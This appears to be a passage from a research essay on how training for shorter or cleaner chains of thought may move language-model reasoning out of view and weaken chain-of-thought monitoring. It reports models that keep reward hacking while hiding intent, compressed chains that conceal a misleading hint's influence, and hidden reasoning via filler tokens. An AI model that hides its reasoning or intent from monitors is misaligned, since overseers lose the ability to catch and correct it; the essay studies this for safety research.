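2. Training in which the steps gradually disappear finds solutions that direct training misses.
3. The disappearance needs no planned order, because a random mixture of chain lengths can work too.
4. Ordinary training already supplies such a mixture, along with a reason to prefer the short chains.

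If all four hold, a developer who only wants cheaper answers could internalize a model's reasoning.

The evidence that layers can replace written reasoning steps is solid for arithmetic but only partial for word problems. Stepwise deletion clearly beats direct training on multiplication and parity, but on word problems Llama 3.2 did worse after stepwise deletion than after direct training. The evidence for training on mixtures of reasoning lengths comes only from small networks on parity and counters, and those mixtures included every length down to zero.

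The claim about ordinary training is the weakest of the four. Reinforcement learning produces chains of different lengths for the same problem because the model samples several attempts. But a reasoning model rarely samples an empty chain, so the mixture contains few direct answers.

Stepwise deletion and reinforcement learning also provide different learning signals. When stepwise deletion removes a token, the model still trains on the correct answer, so it gets a useful gradient even where it would have answered wrongly. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model produces. If the model solves a problem without a certain step one time in five, training can raise that rate, but if it never does, no reward favours skipping the step. Length rewards should therefore extend a partial ability to do steps without writing them more easily than they create a new one, though many small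 extensions could still add up.

The case against accidental internalization rests on the limits of deliberate internalization, and some of those limits matter much more than others. Deliberate internalization has worked only in narrow cases, which is a fair point about that kind of training. It is less reassuring about models in general, which have been getting better at unwritten reasoning without being trained on chains of thought with steps deleted.

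Stepwise deletion also needs correct steps as supervision. Most real tasks don't come with worked chains, but a reasoning model writes its own, and rewarding correct answers probably filters out most of the faulty ones, at least on problems whose answers are hard to guess. Some faulty chains will still reach the right answer by luck.

The number of epochs is a better objection, since developers are unlikely to spend hundreds of epochs removing a long chain by accident. But that objection only applies to internalizing the whole chain, and a model could stop writing out a few important steps much sooner.

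Lost robustness doesn't protect against accidental internalization, because a reward computed on the training problems doesn't fall when the model gets worse on unfamiliar ones. A developer might notice the decline in later tests and go back to an earlier version, but the training itself would continue.

### Three ways to reward a shorter chain

Length pressure is the easiest of these pressures to test. In the most thorough comparison, from October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*) trained three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion weights (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think) on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices. All three training methods gave one point for a correct answer but treated length differently.

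ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens and then checks whether the answer is correct. A response that fits within this limit gets the same reward whether it uses half the tokens or nearly all of them, so the reward creates no pressure to shorten it further.

L1 puts a target length *b* in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. For a response *y* of length |*y*|, the reward is

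$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\big|\,b - |y|\,\big|,$$

where α sets the size of the penalty. A response 100 tokens too short loses as much as one 100 tokens too long. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which they call L1-Low, L1-Medium and L1-High.

The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem. Each gets a length score

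$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The score, multiplied by a weight β, is added to the point for correctness, except that a wrong answer never earns anything for being short. Three correct responses of 300, 600 and 900 tokens score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the model later writes 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the scores are again 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

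GLP is therefore the closest of the three to a deletion curriculum. It keeps rewarding shorter reasoning, however short it already is, but only if the answer is still correct. ThinkPrune and L1 stop applying pressure to shorten the reasoning once it reaches a length the developer chose.

### Predicting the model from its chain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured two properties. Faithfulness, in their sense, is how much a model's chain helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The questions came from seven datasets, most of which ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Three other language models saw the trained model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a related one, first without the chain and then with it. If their accuracy is $a_{\mathrm{no}}$ without the chain and $a_{\mathrm{cot}}$ with it, the score is

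$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{\mathrm{cot}} - a_{\mathrm{no}}}{1 - a_{\mathrm{no}}},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the chain delivers. Going from 80% to 86% would give an NSG (normalized simulatability gain) of 30%.

Three models with five variants each (ThinkPrune, GLP and L1 at three targets) make 15 settings. NSG fell significantly in 11 of them, but the loss did not follow length closely:

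| Model | Method | Cut in chain length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | no reduction |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | no reduction |

Most of the drop in NSG came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that consistency fell by 1 to 9 percentage points where NSG dropped. An explanation can't help an observer predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46).

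The diabetes questions gave the most extreme example. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its chains. After training with L1-Medium, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for prediabetic patients, and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its chains. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

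This is some evidence against successful internalization. If the models had internalized the omitted steps intact, their answers should have stayed about as consistent as before. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models trained on mathematics and Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested them on other subjects, where internalized skills tend to be weakest. Consistency also rose in some cases. On a bank marketing dataset, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%.

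A smaller part of the loss came from the text. On related questions where the model's answer changed, the original chains already misled the observers, lowering their accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After length training, the observers lost another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting what swayed the answer

The other property is monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added something to a question that might change the model's answer, then asked another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge from the chain of thought alone whether it had. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor correctly identifies both the answers that were influenced and those that weren't.

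One test added information about a user's opinions, either stated outright or implied by emails or browsing history, to see whether the model would tailor its advice. Chains of thought up to 70% shorter still revealed this tailoring, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. Even the shortest chains began by summarizing the user's profile.

The other test used 150 medical exam questions with a misleading sentence that named a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. L1-Low was the exception, losing more than 0.2 on all three models, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

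The loss tracked how far training had shortened the chain relative to the same model's original length, with a correlation of 0.68. Absolute length doesn't explain it, since Olmo3-7B with L1-Low wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune but scored 0.49 against 0.83. A fixed minimum number of tokens would therefore be a poor safeguard, because a length that is ample for one model can be a severe cut for another.

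The compressed models concealed the misleading sentence's influence in two ways. Among responses that gave the answer the sentence suggested, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the sentence in 40% of its L1-Low chains, compared with 6% before training. For example, one question described a surgical patient with a high fever and rigid muscles, for whom the correct drug is dantrolene, and an added sentence said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. The original model cited that sentence as its reason for choosing cyproheptadine, while the L1-Low model gave a clinical argument for the same wrong answer. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with its own medical judgement, which it did in 37% of such responses, up from 11%.

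Neither behaviour requires reasoning to have become internal. Following a hint takes one step, picking the option it names, and a model could always do that without writing out any reasoning. The training reduced the models' propensity to disclose, but this doesn't show whether a task that needed written steps had stopped needing them.

Earlier experiments on length penalties, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize, had mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. This probably let them avoid the penalty, because a counter that splits text at spaces finds very few words in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it on toy tasks, using a penalty on chains above a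 set length. All these results, including those of October 2026, come from fairly simple settings, and none covers agents that do long tasks with tools, where a developer would most want a monitor.

### Penalizing what the steps contain

Penalties on content have more consistent effects. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model when its chain of thought showed that it was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. This is the best evidence that penalizing the text can remove reasoning from view, but it doesn't show where the reasoning went. The model may have planned the cheat in its hidden states or in blander words. It may also have done little planning, since many cheats don't need much.

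Some developers apply this kind of pressure. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of published training methods, describes an open-model developer that trained its model's chains heavily against a reward model (a network that scores responses). The developer had to keep catching its model exploiting the reward model, which had a bias related to chain length. If such training became common, monitoring results from models with unsupervised chains might not apply to models trained this way.

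Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability. The amount seems to matter, but nobody has published a threshold yet.

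Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose chains had become harder to monitor, one by compression, one by training against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The result fits the view that compression mainly changes what a model writes, but a model that had internalized its reasoning could also learn to write an informative account of it again.

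### Unwritten reasoning that grows by itself

All these experiments start from a written chain and apply training pressure to it. A model can also get better at reasoning without a written chain by getting better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that no-CoT ability improves with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also improve no-CoT ability.

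By contrast, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, and concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

A link between perplexity and silent reasoning is plausible because ordinary writing leaves out most of the working. A text may give a total straight after the figures, and a model that computes the total predicts the next token better than one that guesses. Pretraining would then reward unwritten calculation without anyone intending it. Pretraining text also resembles the mixture of chain lengths that worked for Tsilivis and colleagues. This explanation is untested, and even if correct, it would not show that models silently go through the same steps they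 would otherwise have written.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the correlation and asks all leading developers to publish it for their own models. The post also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it writes a token. If so, part of its advantage in silent reasoning could come from extra serial depth, the resource that ordinary transformers lack. This is the model that stood out for its unwritten mathematics in the tests 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it, records a decrease in how much incriminating information its chains contain.

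The trend extends beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds to the UK institute's warning that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for unwritten reasoning in a more controlled way, by giving models filler tokens. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Each model had to answer either immediately or after a fixed sequence, such as a list of animals. The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 points, although the gain depended heavily on the model, the task and the type of filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 also satisfied a hidden arithmetic rule in its answers without losing accuracy on the main task.

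Not all of the gain came from extra reasoning. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so the model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change where attention goes or shift the positions of later tokens.

Their attempts to train the ability are most relevant here. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain filler tokens but no benefit that held up when they tested it, and ordinary fine-tuning failed too. Pretraining seems to have produced this form of invisible reasoning as a by-product, but their direct attempts to strengthen it in a large model did not work.

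### Telling shorter text from internalized reasoning

Of the pressures developers apply for other reasons, only better pretraining and some architecture changes have a demonstrated link to more reasoning inside the model. They let a model do more without writing out its steps, but they don't directly remove anything from the chain of thought. Rewards for brevity shorten the chain and, when the compression is severe, remove mentions of what influenced the answer. Penalties on its content can hide a model's intent, but the evidence doesn't show whether the reasoning is in the hidden states or in disguised wording.

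Accuracy with the chain switched off would separate the possibilities. The experiment could start from one reasoning model and problems that it solves only by writing out steps, preferably with known intermediate values, such as long counters or chains of sums. One copy would train with a reward for correct answers only. A second would train with the same reward plus GLP's length term, and a third by stepwise deletion. At regular intervals the researchers would force each copy to answer at once. The two explanations predict different results for the copy with the length term:

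| Measurement | Training only shortened the text | Reasoning moved inside |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no chain, compared with the correctness-only copy | About the same | Higher, and rising as the chains shrink |
| Accuracy when only the remaining steps are cut | Falls sharply | Falls little |
| Intermediate values that the model has stopped writing | Absent from the hidden states, or present without affecting the answer | Readable in the hidden states, and swapping them changes the answer |

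The copy trained only for correctness is essential because reinforcement learning might improve direct answers even without length pressure. The copy trained with stepwise deletion shows whether the test can detect internalization in that model at all. Each copy would need many random seeds because the results of stepwise deletion vary widely between runs.

The same design would work for penalties on content. Instead of penalizing length, the researchers could penalize the model for writing a particular intermediate value that the answer depends on. If accuracy holds up, they could check whether the value appears in disguise elsewhere in the chain, and whether it is encoded in the hidden states.
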